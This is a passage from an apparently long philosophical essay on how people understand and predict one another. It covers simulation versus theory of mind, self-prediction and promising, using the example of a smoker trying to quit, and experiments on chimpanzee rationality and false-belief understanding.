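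To predict all this from a theory of minds, he would need generalisations that specify, for any set of beliefs about pipes, schools, budgets or anything else, which other beliefs bear on them and how much. Philosophers call part of this difficulty the frame problem, and nobody had stated a general solution when Heal wrote. She points out that the theory account implies that such a solution exists and that each of us mastered it as a small child. It is easier for Anna's colleague to think about burst pipes and schools himself, since he and Anna mostly find the same things relevant.

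Heal grants that we know some general truths about minds, for example that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But she denies that such truths tell us where particular beliefs will lead someone with a particular desire. She does not try to prove that no human being could ever know a theory that could tell us this. Her argument is therefore strong against the claim that we already use a complete theory of minds, but much weaker against the possibility that scientists will find one.

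The English philosopher and historian R. G. Collingwood had described historical understanding in a similar way in *The Idea of History* (1946), a book that strongly influenced Dray. Collingwood imagined a historian reading a Roman emperor's edict. Besides translating the words, the historian must picture the situation as the emperor saw it, consider what the emperor could have done about it, and see for himself the reasons for choosing one course over the others. Collingwood called this re-enacting the emperor's thought, and he insisted that the historian also judges the thought as he rethinks it. The historian may notice, for example, that the emperor overlooked a better way to collect taxes.

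Collingwood believed that we can re-enact thoughts but not mere sensations and feelings. Similarly, Heal (2003) holds in *Simulation, Theory and Content* that simulation is central to understanding the content of people's mental states, meaning what they think and want, but much less clearly useful for understanding other aspects of their minds. For example, I cannot work out how a drug you have taken will affect your mood just by thinking about the drug, because I need to know what it does to people.

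This makes the missed flights an awkward example for Heal, although they suit Goldman. Anna's thoughts about the pipe follow from one another, and her colleague can reason through them too. But Mr Tees has no better reason to be upset than Mr Crane, so nobody could arrive at his extra distress by reasoning well from his situation. If the students simulated him, they must have reproduced a quirk of feeling as well as his reasoning.

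### Following beliefs one does not understand

Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, reply to Heal with an example about an invented religion. Pam belongs to it, and Jack finds its vocabulary meaningless. He learns that she believes a hostile "bekong" is trying to undermine her friend Sam's "Clear", along with two equally obscure things, but he can't tell whether she also believes that Sam will lose his Clear. After someone tells him four more of her beliefs, about when bekongs succeed and who is protected from them, he works out that she probably does, though he still doesn't know what a bekong is. Nichols and Stich conclude that he had lacked information about Pam's beliefs, not an ability to think about bekongs.

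The example shows that someone can predict a person's thoughts without understanding what those thoughts are about. But somebody who did understand the religion had already selected the four beliefs Jack needed from everything Pam believes. If Jack had received a thousand of her beliefs in no particular order, including unrelated ones such as her views on parking, he would have had trouble telling which ones she would use to answer the question. Heal's argument was about this kind of selection, which the example does not address.

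Nichols and Stich also accept a weaker version of her claim. If Stich wants to predict what Nichols will get when he adds 123, 456 and 789, the obvious method is to add them himself. Knowledge of psychology would not help him much. They say that we do this sort of thing all the time, that we usually could not do without it, and that nobody has ever denied it. Even this weaker version implies that Anna's colleague relies on what he knows about schools as well as on what he knows about Anna.

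### Where simulation fails

To simulate someone well, we need to know how they differ from us. In a test that Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer devised, a puppet called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a box, and his mother moves it to a cupboard while he is out playing. Five-year-olds say that Maxi will look in the box. Younger children tend to say the cupboard, where they know the chocolate is. On the simulation account, the younger children have failed to set aside their own knowledge, while on the theory account they do not yet have a theory that allows for false beliefs. Davies found that both sides could explain the results.

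Adults make related mistakes, such as assuming that others know what they know. Simulation theorists take these errors as support for their view, because people who use their own minds as models would be expected to attribute too much of themselves to others. But correcting the errors takes evidence about the other person. Suppose I want to know how an acquaintance will vote, and the choice seems obvious to me. I may remember remarks she has made, or how she dresses, and try to imagine being someone who says and wears such things. A forecaster would start from the same evidence but could predict her vote without imagining being her. Andrews (2012) argues in *Do Apes Read Minds?* that people often skip this step too, relying on character or social role instead.

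A more serious problem arises when people cannot predict even their own reactions. In an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer published in 1975, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their own tickets and others were given theirs. When the seller later asked what they would sell their tickets for, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Stich and Nichols argued that people who hear about the experiment do not expect this gap, though they should if they make their predictions by running their own decision-making from the same starting point.

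One reply is that the people predicting do not have the same starting point as the people choosing, since reading that someone chose a ticket is a poor substitute for choosing and keeping one. That may well be true, but if defenders of simulation blame every failed prediction on bad inputs, no experiment could count against it. (Buchanan's rule was meant to stop economists from rescuing their forecasts in much the same way.) Heal replied instead that simulation covers only rational thinking, and that the effect of choosing a ticket is not rational. Nichols and Stich answer that no ordinary standard of rationality separates the reactions people predict well from those they predict badly. The case of Mr Tees supports their answer, because if the students were right about him, they predicted a reaction no more rational than asking $8.67 for a one-dollar ticket.

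Kahneman and Tversky expected simulation to mislead planners too, because we judge a plan by how easily we can imagine it working. Each step looks likely to succeed, so the whole plan does. But if each of a plan's ten independent steps has a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60 per cent. Someone who thinks through a friend's plan step by step will probably share her confidence. This helps him understand why she is confident, but it doesn't help him forecast when she will finish.

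Most philosophers and psychologists in this debate have therefore settled on mixed accounts, in which people use both theory and simulation. According to a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article revised in 2017, this was the consensus, but the evidence did not show how much each contributes. Some of the best evidence comes from Huntington's disease, which can damage the capacity to feel disgust. Patients with this damage have difficulty recognising disgust in other people's faces, even though they see the faces well enough, still know what disgust is, and can recognise it from other visual cues. So we may need our own capacity for disgust to recognise it in a face, while general knowledge is enough when we see someone push away a plate of rotten food.

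The two methods can also work together in a single prediction. I may know that little Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and apply that rule without imagining anything. But if the dollar he finds is the one his sister lost this morning, and she is crying about it, I will probably make an exception. I do this by thinking about what it would be like to find that dollar, not by consulting a list of exceptions.

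### Lawful results without the use of laws

If people understand each other by simulation, they can do so without using laws of behaviour, but such laws may still exist. I could predict your pulse from my own without knowing any cardiology, even though both our hearts follow the laws of physiology. Goldman may be right that none of the students consulted a law about disappointment, but it may still be a law that narrower misses upset people more. A researcher could test this by interviewing passengers at an airport.

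Even simulation seems to follow rules. When people imagine how an accident could have been avoided, they tend to change something unusual back to normal. Kahneman and Tversky told students about a Mr Jones, who died on his way home when a drugged teenager drove a truck into his car at a crossing. In one version, Mr Jones had left work at his usual time but taken an unusual route along the shore. In the other, he had left early and taken his usual route. The students had to complete the family's thought, "If only...". When the route was unusual, 33 students changed it, compared with 8 when it was his usual one. When he had left early, 16 changed the time, compared with 2 when he had left at his usual time. Nobody suggested that he might have reached the crossing two or three seconds sooner, which would also have saved him.

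The students' answers also depended on whose relatives they spoke for. When the story included more about the teenager, 68 per cent of those who spoke for his relatives removed him from the scene, most often by keeping the car keys from him. Only 28 per cent of those who spoke for Mr Jones's relatives mentioned the teenager. Kahneman and Tversky remarked on the "surprising tidiness" of the rules. A researcher who knew these rules could predict what bereaved families are likely to say without imagining himself in their place.

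Simulating someone is also not the same as taking the participant's stance. Crusoe could have worked out that Friday would accept two fish at dusk by imagining how hungry he himself would be after a day's work, much as some apes seem to use their own experience to anticipate what others will do. Most of us probably also take the intentional stance by simulation, since the easiest way to work out what a rational agent would do is to ask what we would do ourselves.

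Still, Heal and Collingwood are right that following someone's reasoning involves more than knowing its conclusion. When Anna turns pale at the news of the burst pipe, her colleague can see why. Because he has thought about the school himself, he can also see that her son is in the other building, and he can tell her so. Someone using a table of how parents react to bad news could also have predicted her alarm, but could not have told her where her son was. A defender of reduction can still reply, as with the vote, that this extra knowledge is about the school and not about Anna.

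## A smoker's promise to quit

Anna's colleague could discuss her reasons for leaving the meeting without predicting anything, but someone who hears a promise also has to decide whether to believe it. Kornblith's *Against Strawsonian Epistemology* describes a smoker called Mary who wants to quit and has failed many times. Her friend Ibrahim is worried about her health and asks her to promise that she will quit. Should Mary believe that she will, and should Ibrahim?

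The statistics are discouraging. According to CDC's *Adult Smoking Cessation*, about two thirds of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit, 53.3 per cent tried, and 8.8 per cent succeeded. The latest success rate from ODPHP, the US government's office for disease prevention, is 11.4 per cent for 2024. Both success rates include smokers who never tried, so the 2022 figures suggest that roughly one in six of those who tried succeeded. The rate for a single attempt is probably lower, since many people try more than once a year. Mary's chances also depend on which group we put her in. In 2024, 15.6 per cent of smokers aged 18 to 44 quit, but only 4.8 per cent of those aged 45 to 64.

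### Deciding to quit and predicting it

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran distinguishes two ways of finding out what one thinks. If someone asks me whether I believe there will be a third world war, I normally answer by thinking about world politics, not about myself. But a man in therapy might discover that he believes his missing brother is dead, because only that belief explains his behaviour. He can report this belief as he would someone else's, but if he sees no good reason to think his brother is dead, he cannot avow it, that is, put it forward as his own view. Moran describes such a person as estranged from his belief.

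The same contrast applies to action. Mary can ask what she *will* do and answer from her record, as a bookmaker would. She can also ask what *to* do, consider her lungs and Ibrahim's worry, and make up her mind. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, points out that both questions can lead to the same expectation. A player may predict that she will lose a match because her opponent is better, or decide to lose it to save her strength. She bases the prediction on evidence and the decision on what she sees in favour of losing.

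Someone who predicts their own decision still has to make it. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who can control a volunteer's thoughts through a chip in his brain. They tell him they will make him go for a walk at lunchtime, and he believes them. To walk intentionally, he still has to decide to walk, and knowing that he will decide is not the same as deciding. Likewise, Mary's record may convince her that she will accept a cigarette at Friday's party, but when somebody offers her one, she will still have to decide whether to take it.

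### Betting on one's own choice

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn drew the stronger conclusion that while Mary is deciding whether to take the cigarette, she should not assign any probability to taking it. They relied on a common way of measuring probabilities by bets. If Mary would pay at most seven dollars for a ticket that pays ten dollars if it rains, her probability of rain is 0.7.

Levi's argument, applied to the party, goes like this:

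1. Refusing the cigarette is worth $10 to Mary, all things considered, and taking it is worth $6.
2. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she will refuse. She should then pay at most $7 for a ticket that pays $10 if she refuses.
3. Someone offers her this ticket for $7 while she is still deciding. She now has four options, with the values below.

| | Refuses the cigarette | Takes the cigarette |
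|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket | $13 | −$1 |
| Does not buy it | $10 | $6 |

4. Buying and refusing is the best option, and it remains the best at any price below $10. Even at $9.90 it is worth $10.10.
5. She should therefore be willing to pay up to the full $10. If her probability is the price divided by the prize, it is 1, so she is certain to refuse. This contradicts the 70 per cent she started with.
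6. Levi also held that if someone is certain she will not do something, it is not an option for her. Taking the cigarette is then no longer an option, and she has nothing left to decide.

If this were right, the only options open to anyone would be the rational ones, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoided this result by rejecting the second step. Spohn argued that Mary's interest in such tickets does not depend on the odds. Suppose smoking is worth $4 more to her than refusing. A $10 ticket that pays $15 if she refuses would gain her $5, which is enough to make refusing the better choice. A $4 ticket that pays $6 has the same odds but would gain her only $2, which is not enough. Because the tickets pay her to refuse, they do not measure how likely she thinks she is to refuse.

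Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, replies that both arguments assume Mary knows what she will do once she has bought the ticket. She may be right to want to buy the ticket and then refuse to smoke, but that does not make buying it wise. Similarly, a driver behind a slow vehicle would like to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. If Mary thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she will smoke anyway, she loses $2.90 on average by buying a ticket that costs $9.90.

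In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi answered that buying the ticket and refusing the cigarette is a single option under Mary's control, so she has no room for doubt about whether she would carry it out. If she treats her refusal as something that may or may not happen, she is no longer deliberating about it. He claimed that probabilities for one's own choices are useless to someone who is deciding, and denied having called them incoherent. His answer works for an agent with complete control over what she is about to do, but a smoker at a party is unlikely to have that control.

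Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, blame the use of bets to measure belief. An offer to bet on an event can change how likely the event is, so we cannot equate a person's degree of belief with the odds she would accept. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rejects the main arguments for Levi and Spohn's thesis and suggests several uses for the probabilities they wanted to ban. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a core of the thesis but think some of the disagreement is about words.

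This disagreement does not affect Mary's promise, because Levi allowed people to assign probabilities to their future choices. She has promised to refuse thousands of cigarettes, and she can be deciding about only one of them now. If she has a 99.5 per cent chance of not smoking each day, whatever happened on the other days, her chance of getting through six months is only about 41 per cent. She could therefore be right to feel confident every evening about the next day, but wrong to feel confident about the whole six months.

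### Planning around a forecast

Hieronymi thinks a person can even be certain of a decision before making it. Suppose you have not decided whether to adopt a child, but your best friend is sure you will, and you trust her judgement. You don't need to forget her forecast as you come to see the reasons for adopting, and you will probably be impressed by how well she knows you. Deciding is pointless only when the outcome does not depend on the decision. If you have a 30 per cent chance of developing a genetic disease and nothing you do can change it, you have nothing to decide, even though the outcome is uncertain. Mary's one chance in six is different because it depends on what she does.

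She has reasons to quit, but her record suggests that she will relapse. The sensible response is to use that record to avoid another relapse. If she has always relapsed while drinking with the same colleagues, she can stay away from them for a while or bring Ibrahim along. She can also get treatment. The National Cancer Institute considers medication combined with counselling especially effective, yet only 38.3 per cent of the Americans who tried to quit in 2022 used either.

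Mary could also use the record as an excuse. In an example from Stephen White's *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), a man whose doctor has put him on a strict diet doubts he will keep to it for long, so he sees little point in passing up the extra-cheese pizza at lunch. Mary might reason that she will be smoking again by June, so she may as well have a cigarette tonight. White argues that we may take our failings into account, but may not use them to justify pleasures we would have to give up if we were stronger. If Mary is sure she will smoke at her sister's wedding, she can at least plan to do it away from her cousin, who is also trying to quit.

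Berislav Marušić thinks that Mary may go further and believe that she will succeed. If she promises to quit while doubting that she will, she seems insincere, and if she believes that she will despite the evidence, she seems irrational. In *Promising against the Evidence* (2013), he argues that she can promise sincerely without being irrational. Because quitting is up to her, what she can rationally believe she will do depends partly on her reasons for quitting.

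Kornblith objects that this gives Ibrahim no reason to believe her. If he asks how he can know she will keep her promise, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen would have her reply, "You heard me!" Ibrahim has heard her before, so that answer should worry him. She would do better to tell him that making a promise has helped her do other difficult things, if it has. But to know this, she has to look at her own behaviour as an observer would.

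Kornblith is right about what Mary should believe. Her reasons for quitting are also reasons to think she will try, but she had most of them when she failed before. She can promise sincerely more easily than Marušić suggests, by intending to quit, doing what she can to make it likely, and not hiding her record from Ibrahim.

### What resentment and gratitude presuppose

Ibrahim cannot decide for Mary, but he has more than the forecast, as P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) explains. Strawson observed how much we care about the attitudes behind what other people do to us. If someone steps on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent it only in the second case. Resentment presupposes that the other person owed me some regard and failed to show it, and gratitude that he showed me more goodwill than I could demand. If cigarettes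 disappeared from the shops and Mary had to stop, Ibrahim would be glad but would have no reason to be grateful to her.

Strawson called these feelings reactive attitudes and described two kinds of reason for suspending them. The first kind concerns only the act. If Mary misses Ibrahim's birthday because her train broke down, he has nothing to resent, but he still regards her as someone he could resent. The second kind concerns the person, who may be under extraordinary strain, severely ill or still a small child. We then tend to take the objective attitude and try to manage or treat the person. Strawson said we can fight or even negotiate with someone we see this way, but cannot quarrel or reason with him.

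An Open University course on the essay mentions an addict as someone we may excuse in this way. Mary is a borderline case, because nicotine is addictive but she can still explain herself and plan. Strawson, like Bagnoli, noted that people also withdraw from competent adults to protect themselves. Ibrahim might start hiding Mary's lighters after her fourth relapse without discussing it with her.

Determinism is the thesis that earlier causes make every event inevitable, including every choice. Many philosophers have thought that if it is true, nobody deserves resentment or gratitude. Strawson replied that we usually suspend these attitudes when someone acts by accident or in ignorance, or is deranged or immature, and determinism does not imply that this is true of everyone. He also thought that we could not give up these attitudes altogether, and that if we could, it would be rational to decide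 by asking what human life would gain or lose, not whether determinism is true.

In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020), Hieronymi complains that readers have neglected Strawson's central argument or reduced it to a claim about what we are psychologically able to do. The argument is that no general thesis could give us a reason to abandon the reactive attitudes. Strawson said that abnormality cannot be everyone's condition. That remark is weak on its own, because if a gas in the air left all of us unable to weigh reasons, we would all have an excuse. The argument succeeds only if determinism does not take away our ability to weigh reasons, and there is no obvious reason why it should. A complete account of what caused Mary to refuse a cigarette could include her remembering her promise to Ibrahim.

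### Trusting Mary and forecasting her

Marušić and White, who discussed Marge and the ring, also apply Strawson's contrast to assurances about the future. Suppose your partner has betrayed your trust and now tells you that it will not happen again. You can believe them or distrust them, or you can work out from their character and circumstances that there is a 60 per cent chance they will keep their word. If you work out the chance, you are neither believing nor distrusting them, because you have used other facts to settle the question. Similarly, if Ibrahim answers Mary's promise by telling her that one in six people succeed, he is not taking her word for anything, though he is not calling her a liar.

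They think trust can be reasonable, and they adopt Tyler Burge's view that we are entitled to accept what a rational person tells us unless we have a special reason for doubt. So we can reasonably form a belief either by taking someone's word or by weighing evidence about her, and we may sometimes owe it to her to take her word. But Mary's earlier failures seem to give Ibrahim a special reason to doubt her promise. He could simply believe her if she told him that she had not smoked on Tuesday, because she would know, but she is much less able to know whether she will smoke next March.

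Kornblith denies that trust and evidence compete. When his wife says she will be late for dinner, he believes her without reviewing her record, but he does so because she has been honest for decades. His friend Jerry is always too generous about his own children, so Kornblith discounts what Jerry says about them, and they remain friends. People can adjust their trust to the evidence without thinking about it at the time.

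A forecaster can also use the promise itself. Suppose smokers who quit are three times as likely as those who fail to have made a promise like Mary's, with a plan for avoiding temptation. Her odds of quitting then rise from 1:5 to 3:5, or from about 17 per cent to 37.5 per cent. The factor of three is invented, but researchers could measure the real one. If Ibrahim ignores both figures and believes out of loyalty that she will quit, he is engaging in wishful thinking.

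Marušić and White could reply that Ibrahim would then be treating Mary's promise as a symptom, when she meant it as a commitment to him. That would be true if he used the promise only as evidence. But Kornblith uses "objective attitude" to mean basing one's opinion of someone on evidence, whereas Strawson's objective attitude also excludes resentment and real argument. So Ibrahim can estimate Mary's chances from the evidence and still tell her that her plan for Friday is a bad one, and be angry if she doesn't try.

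Forecasting someone's behaviour can still hurt them. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* gives the example of a partner who smells alcohol when you come home and believes that you are drinking again. You may resent the belief even if your partner says nothing. The paper denies that beliefs can wrong people, and it is hard to see what Ibrahim has done wrong if he smells smoke on Mary's coat and suspects that she has been smoking. But he should ask her, because she may have picked up the smell in a crowded bus shelter. Asking is courteous and a good way to improve his forecast.

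### The doctor, the parent and the friend

Mary's doctor has to predict her and reason with her in the same conversation. He needs relapse rates to choose a treatment, but the treatment will not work unless she agrees to it and follows it. He may also know better than she does why she relapses. Kornblith cites a study by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which many people preferred one pair of tights to others because it was on the right, though they credited its good qualities. Mary may sincerely blame stress at work when a diary of her cigarettes would link her relapses to Friday drinks. If the doctor shows her the diary, she can use this evidence about herself to decide what to do. Strawson recognised a similar mixture in bringing up children, since parents cannot take a pure form of either attitude towards a young child.

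What the doctor tells Mary may affect what she does, much as a published poll can affect an election. *Don't try to quit cold turkey* criticises English health authorities for a campaign that told smokers not to try to stop without help, arguing that it undermined smokers' trust in their own ability to quit. The doctor can avoid this without hiding the figures by telling Mary that most attempts fail and then discussing what she could do differently this time.

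The philosopher Victoria McGeer (2014) uses this influence to defend the participant's stance. She reads Strawson's defence of responsibility as openly consequentialist, meaning that it appeals to the effects of holding people responsible. On her view, treating people as answerable helps to make them answerable. Parents ask a three-year-old why she hit her brother long before she can give a sensible answer, and she learns to have reasons partly because people keep asking for them. If Ibrahim asks Mary every Sunday how her week went, she may start to think on Friday about what she will have to tell him.

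This causal claim is plausible, but it could be false of Mary, who might start hiding her cigarettes to avoid the conversation. A researcher could test it by asking the friends of some smokers to hold them to their promises and comparing the results with those of other smokers. If McGeer is right, a good forecaster will take the effect into account, so her view does not identify anything that prediction must miss. But it does give Ibrahim a reason to do more than predict, because his questions may improve Mary's chances.

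Marušić's *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* distinguishes trust, which he regards as a kind of belief, from reliance, which is a kind of action. Ibrahim can rely on Mary by booking a non-smoking room for their holiday, because he thinks this will encourage her. He cannot trust her for the same reason, because the good that trusting her would do is not evidence that she will keep her promise. For now, he should believe that she is sincere, doubt that she will quit for good this time, and hold her to her promise anyway.

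Someone could therefore predict Mary's behaviour without missing any fact about her, and still lack the relationship that Ibrahim has with her. Suppose a stranger could foresee that she will smoke on the third of March. He could also know that she will be breaking a promise, why she will do it, what she will say when Ibrahim asks, and whether that will help her stop again. But she has promised the stranger nothing, so he cannot release her from the promise beforehand or forgive her afterwards for breaking it. Ibrahim can do both, even if he did not foresee that she would smoke.

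## Chimpanzees in the laboratory

Crusoe's chimpanzee had purposes and learned his habits, but Crusoe could only predict and manage its behaviour. Experiments with real chimpanzees bear on two questions about this picture: whether chimpanzees act for reasons, and whether they understand that others have minds or only know how others tend to behave.

An agent can act for reasons without understanding minds. Three-year-olds act for reasons well before they can predict that Maxi, whose chocolate was moved while he was away, will look for it where he left it. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli, a leading sceptic about whether chimpanzees understand minds, and the philosopher Caroline Arruda have argued that chimpanzees do act for reasons.

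### Acting for a reason without considering it

Arruda and Povinelli call an action *reason-directed* if it is properly related to something that works as a reason for the agent, and *reason-considered* if the agent also thinks about that reason. They discuss people who drive home on autopilot. A woman thinking about dinner still turns left at the church because that is the way home, without thinking about the turn. If she finds the road closed and weighs two detours, her choice is reason-considered. Arruda and Povinelli argue that chimpanzees can perform reason-directed actions even if they never consider their reasons. They do not base this argument on Dennett's intentional stance, because successfully predicting chimpanzees' behaviour by treating them as agents would not prove that they are agents.

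In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley sets two conditions for acting on a reason of one's own. An agent must be able to use different means to the same end, and to drop a means that stops working. Rats meet the second condition when they press levers, since they press less when pressing no longer brings food. But they keep approaching the place where food usually arrives even when approaching it cancels the delivery, so they don't approach it in order to eat.

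The agent must also be able to make mistakes. A thermostat varies its output to keep a room at 20 degrees. If the room settles at 17, nothing in the thermostat itself makes this a failed attempt at 20 rather than a successful attempt at 17. Hurley thinks animals can make real mistakes because their behaviour is more complex and flexible than a thermostat's, and because evolution has given that behaviour functions it can fail to serve. She admits she has no conclusive argument for this.

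Neither condition requires an animal to use its reasons in every context. Hurley says that animals which act for reasons only in some contexts have "islands of practical rationality", and her main example is a chimpanzee called Sheba. The psychologist Sarah Boysen let Sheba point to one of two dishes of sweets. Another chimpanzee got the sweets in that dish and Sheba got the others, so with four sweets in one dish and one in the other, she should have pointed to the one. Instead, she kept pointing to the larger helping. Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned, and Sheba immediately began to choose the smaller number. When Boysen brought back the sweets, Sheba went back to pointing to the larger helping.

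Perhaps Sheba knew what to do but could not stop herself from pointing at the bigger pile. If so, chimpanzees should do worst when one dish holds real sweets and the other only a numeral. In a later test, three of five chimpanzees did as well with these mixed pairs as with two numerals. Hurley therefore doubts the explanation, though five animals are too few to settle it. People also reason well in some contexts and not in others. Most cannot say which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other", but they solve a problem of the same form when it is about catching someone who took a benefit without meeting the requirement. Sheba's failure with the sweets is therefore weak evidence that she had no reason for choosing the smaller numeral.

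### Giving up a belief when the evidence fails

Anna's colleague could try to change her mind by showing her that written comments do not count as votes. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested whether chimpanzees also change a choice when their grounds for it turn out to be bad. They ran five experiments at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda, all with food hidden in boxes.

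Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) describes the first two experiments, in which a chimpanzee got a clue, chose a box, got a clue favouring the other box and chose again. In one experiment the weak clue was a rattle and the strong one a view of the food through glass. In the other the weak clue was traces of food behind a box and the strong one a rattle. On some trials the first choice counted, so the animals had reason to take it seriously. The fifteen chimpanzees switched much more often when the weak clue came first, so they were not simply trusting the latest clue. The rattle was the weaker clue in one experiment and the stronger in the other, so they were not simply ranking sight above sound either.

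Two further experiments tested how the chimpanzees kept track of what they had learned. When the researchers removed the box with the strongest clue, the chimpanzees chose the one with the weaker clue over a box with none. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* reports that shaking a box a second time changed their minds less than giving them a new kind of clue, such as dropping another piece of food into the box.

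The last experiment is the closest to Anna's case. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract on the same research, says it tested 22 chimpanzees. An animal that had chosen a box because it rattled saw the experimenter take out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. An animal that had seen food through blurry glass then saw either a picture of an apple stuck to a screen or a clear screen. The chimpanzees switched to the other box significantly more often after the stone or the picture, and the difference was about the same for sounds and sights.

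An example with invented figures shows why switching is rational. Suppose a rattle is four times as likely if the food is in the left box, and a trail of peanuts is twice as likely if it is in the right one. Together, the two clues favour the left box by two to one. If it turns out that a stone made the rattle, the rattle is no longer evidence of where the food is. The peanuts alone then favour the right box by two to one, even though the stone is not itself evidence that the food is there.

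*The evolution of rationality* (Krywko, 2025) reports that, according to Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, the animals followed the evidence in about 80 per cent of cases, and about 18 of 20 individuals showed the expected pattern. Engelmann also thinks the results are very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. This is less certain, because a chimpanzee might hear the rattle and expect an apple, then see the stone and stop expecting one, without ever thinking about its evidence as evidence. The leaf and the clear screen rule out a general reaction to surprises, but not this simpler process. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of reason-directed action, but only suggestive evidence that chimpanzees consider their reasons.

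Other tests make the stronger reading more plausible. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose one of two cups and then offered them a smaller but certain reward in exchange. They accepted more often when they had not seen which cup held the food. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain and colleagues showed apes two rewards, let them choose one, and then showed them the rewards again through lenses that changed the rewards' apparent size. When the two views conflicted, the apes looked into the boxes from above before choosing again, starting with the box they had earlier believed held the better reward. Five-year-old children also checked, but three-year-olds did not.

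*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes a test by the same researchers in which a partner looked into the boxes and pointed to one. Children of both ages checked again if the partner contradicted them, but chimpanzees took no notice. The 2026 abstract, however, reports that chimpanzees tested with a competitor changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they themselves did. Both the chimpanzees' evidence and the competitor's differed between these conditions, so the chimpanzees may have been responding mainly to their own lack of evidence. The result was also only just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.043).

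Hanna Schleihauf, who led the 2025 research, told Scientific American that the crucial ingredient in human rationality may be social: "We give and ask for reasons" (*Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*). The chimpanzees in her study could respond to a reason that an experimenter showed them, but nobody could ask them to give reasons of their own.

### Food that a rival has not seen

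In 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues published the best-known evidence that chimpanzees understand something about other minds. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment to deny conspecifics access* describes the set-up, in which two pieces of food lay between a dominant chimpanzee and a subordinate one. The subordinate could see both pieces, but a barrier hid one from the dominant. When the doors opened, subordinates preferred the hidden piece, and they headed for it before the dominant had moved towards the other. Some waited until the dominant had left or turned away before taking it.

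Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) then varied what the dominant had seen earlier. As Hurley recounts, subordinates went for food more often if the dominant had not watched the experimenters hide or move it. They also got more food when a new dominant replaced the one that had watched. So they were responding to what a particular rival had seen earlier as well as to where it was looking now.

*Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes how Juliane Kaminski and colleagues tested whether subordinates might just avoid any food that a dominant has looked at. Two chimpanzees took turns choosing from three buckets, two of which held food. Both had seen the experimenter fill one bucket, but only the subject had seen her fill the other. If the competitor had already chosen, out of the subject's sight, the subject tended to avoid the bucket they had both seen filled, which was probably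 empty by then. A subject who chose first had no reason to avoid that bucket.

Chimpanzees did much worse when a rival or helper was mistaken. In a test Hurley describes, a person watched someone hide food in one of two boxes and then left. While she was away, the hider swapped the boxes. When she came back, she pointed to the wrong one. Children over five chose the other box, but chimpanzees chose the one she pointed to. Hurley suggests that chimpanzees may understand others better when competing for food than when cooperating over it, which would be another example of a skill limited to certain contexts. But they also failed false-belief tests in which they competed for food, so competition cannot be the whole explanation.

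### A rule about behaviour

Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected in 2003 and 2004 that none of these successes requires any understanding of minds. As Andrews explains in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind* (2005), they compare two animals. One remembers how others behave, notices which kinds of behaviour follow which, and uses these regularities to work out what another will probably do. The other does all this and also infers what others see, want or believe.

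The second animal also has to start from behaviour. To infer that the dominant sees a banana, the subordinate must first notice that his head has turned towards it. But she has often watched chimpanzees turn their heads towards food and then take it, so she can predict his next move from the turn of his head, whether or not she also thinks "he sees it". Povinelli and Vonk concluded that an experiment with familiar cues cannot distinguish the two animals. They thought people also manage much of their social life without thinking about minds.

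On Povinelli and Vonk's account, chimpanzees treat each other much as the watcher treated the postman. Their objection is about what we can infer from the experiments, and does not prove that chimpanzees lack a concept of seeing. They called for tests in new situations, where an animal would have no regularity to rely on.

### Where apes look before a man searches

Apes that fail to act on someone's false belief might still anticipate what that person will do. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), tracked the eyes of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans as they watched short films. In one, a man sees an apelike character, King Kong, hide in one of two haystacks. While the man is away, King Kong leaves. The man then returns and walks towards the space between the haystacks. An ape that expects him to act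 on his false belief should look at the haystack where he thinks King Kong is.

Of 40 apes, 30 looked at one of the haystacks as he approached, and 20 of those looked first at the one where he would expect King Kong. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. In a second film, King Kong stole a stone and hid it in one of two boxes. Of 30 apes, 22 looked at a box, and 17 of those looked first at the expected one. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in sixty. All but one of these apes had also watched the haystack film.

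The researchers made two versions of each film so that an ape could not succeed in both by always looking at the first or last hiding place. In both versions, King Kong or the stone moved from one hiding place to the other before disappearing. The man should search the second place if he saw this move and the first if he missed it. The researchers also checked that the apes had watched the moves the man missed.

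The researchers conceded that everything the apes did still fits the rule that agents search for things where they last saw them. An ape could have learned this rule, or been born with it, without understanding that people have beliefs.

### A barrier that only some apes had seen through

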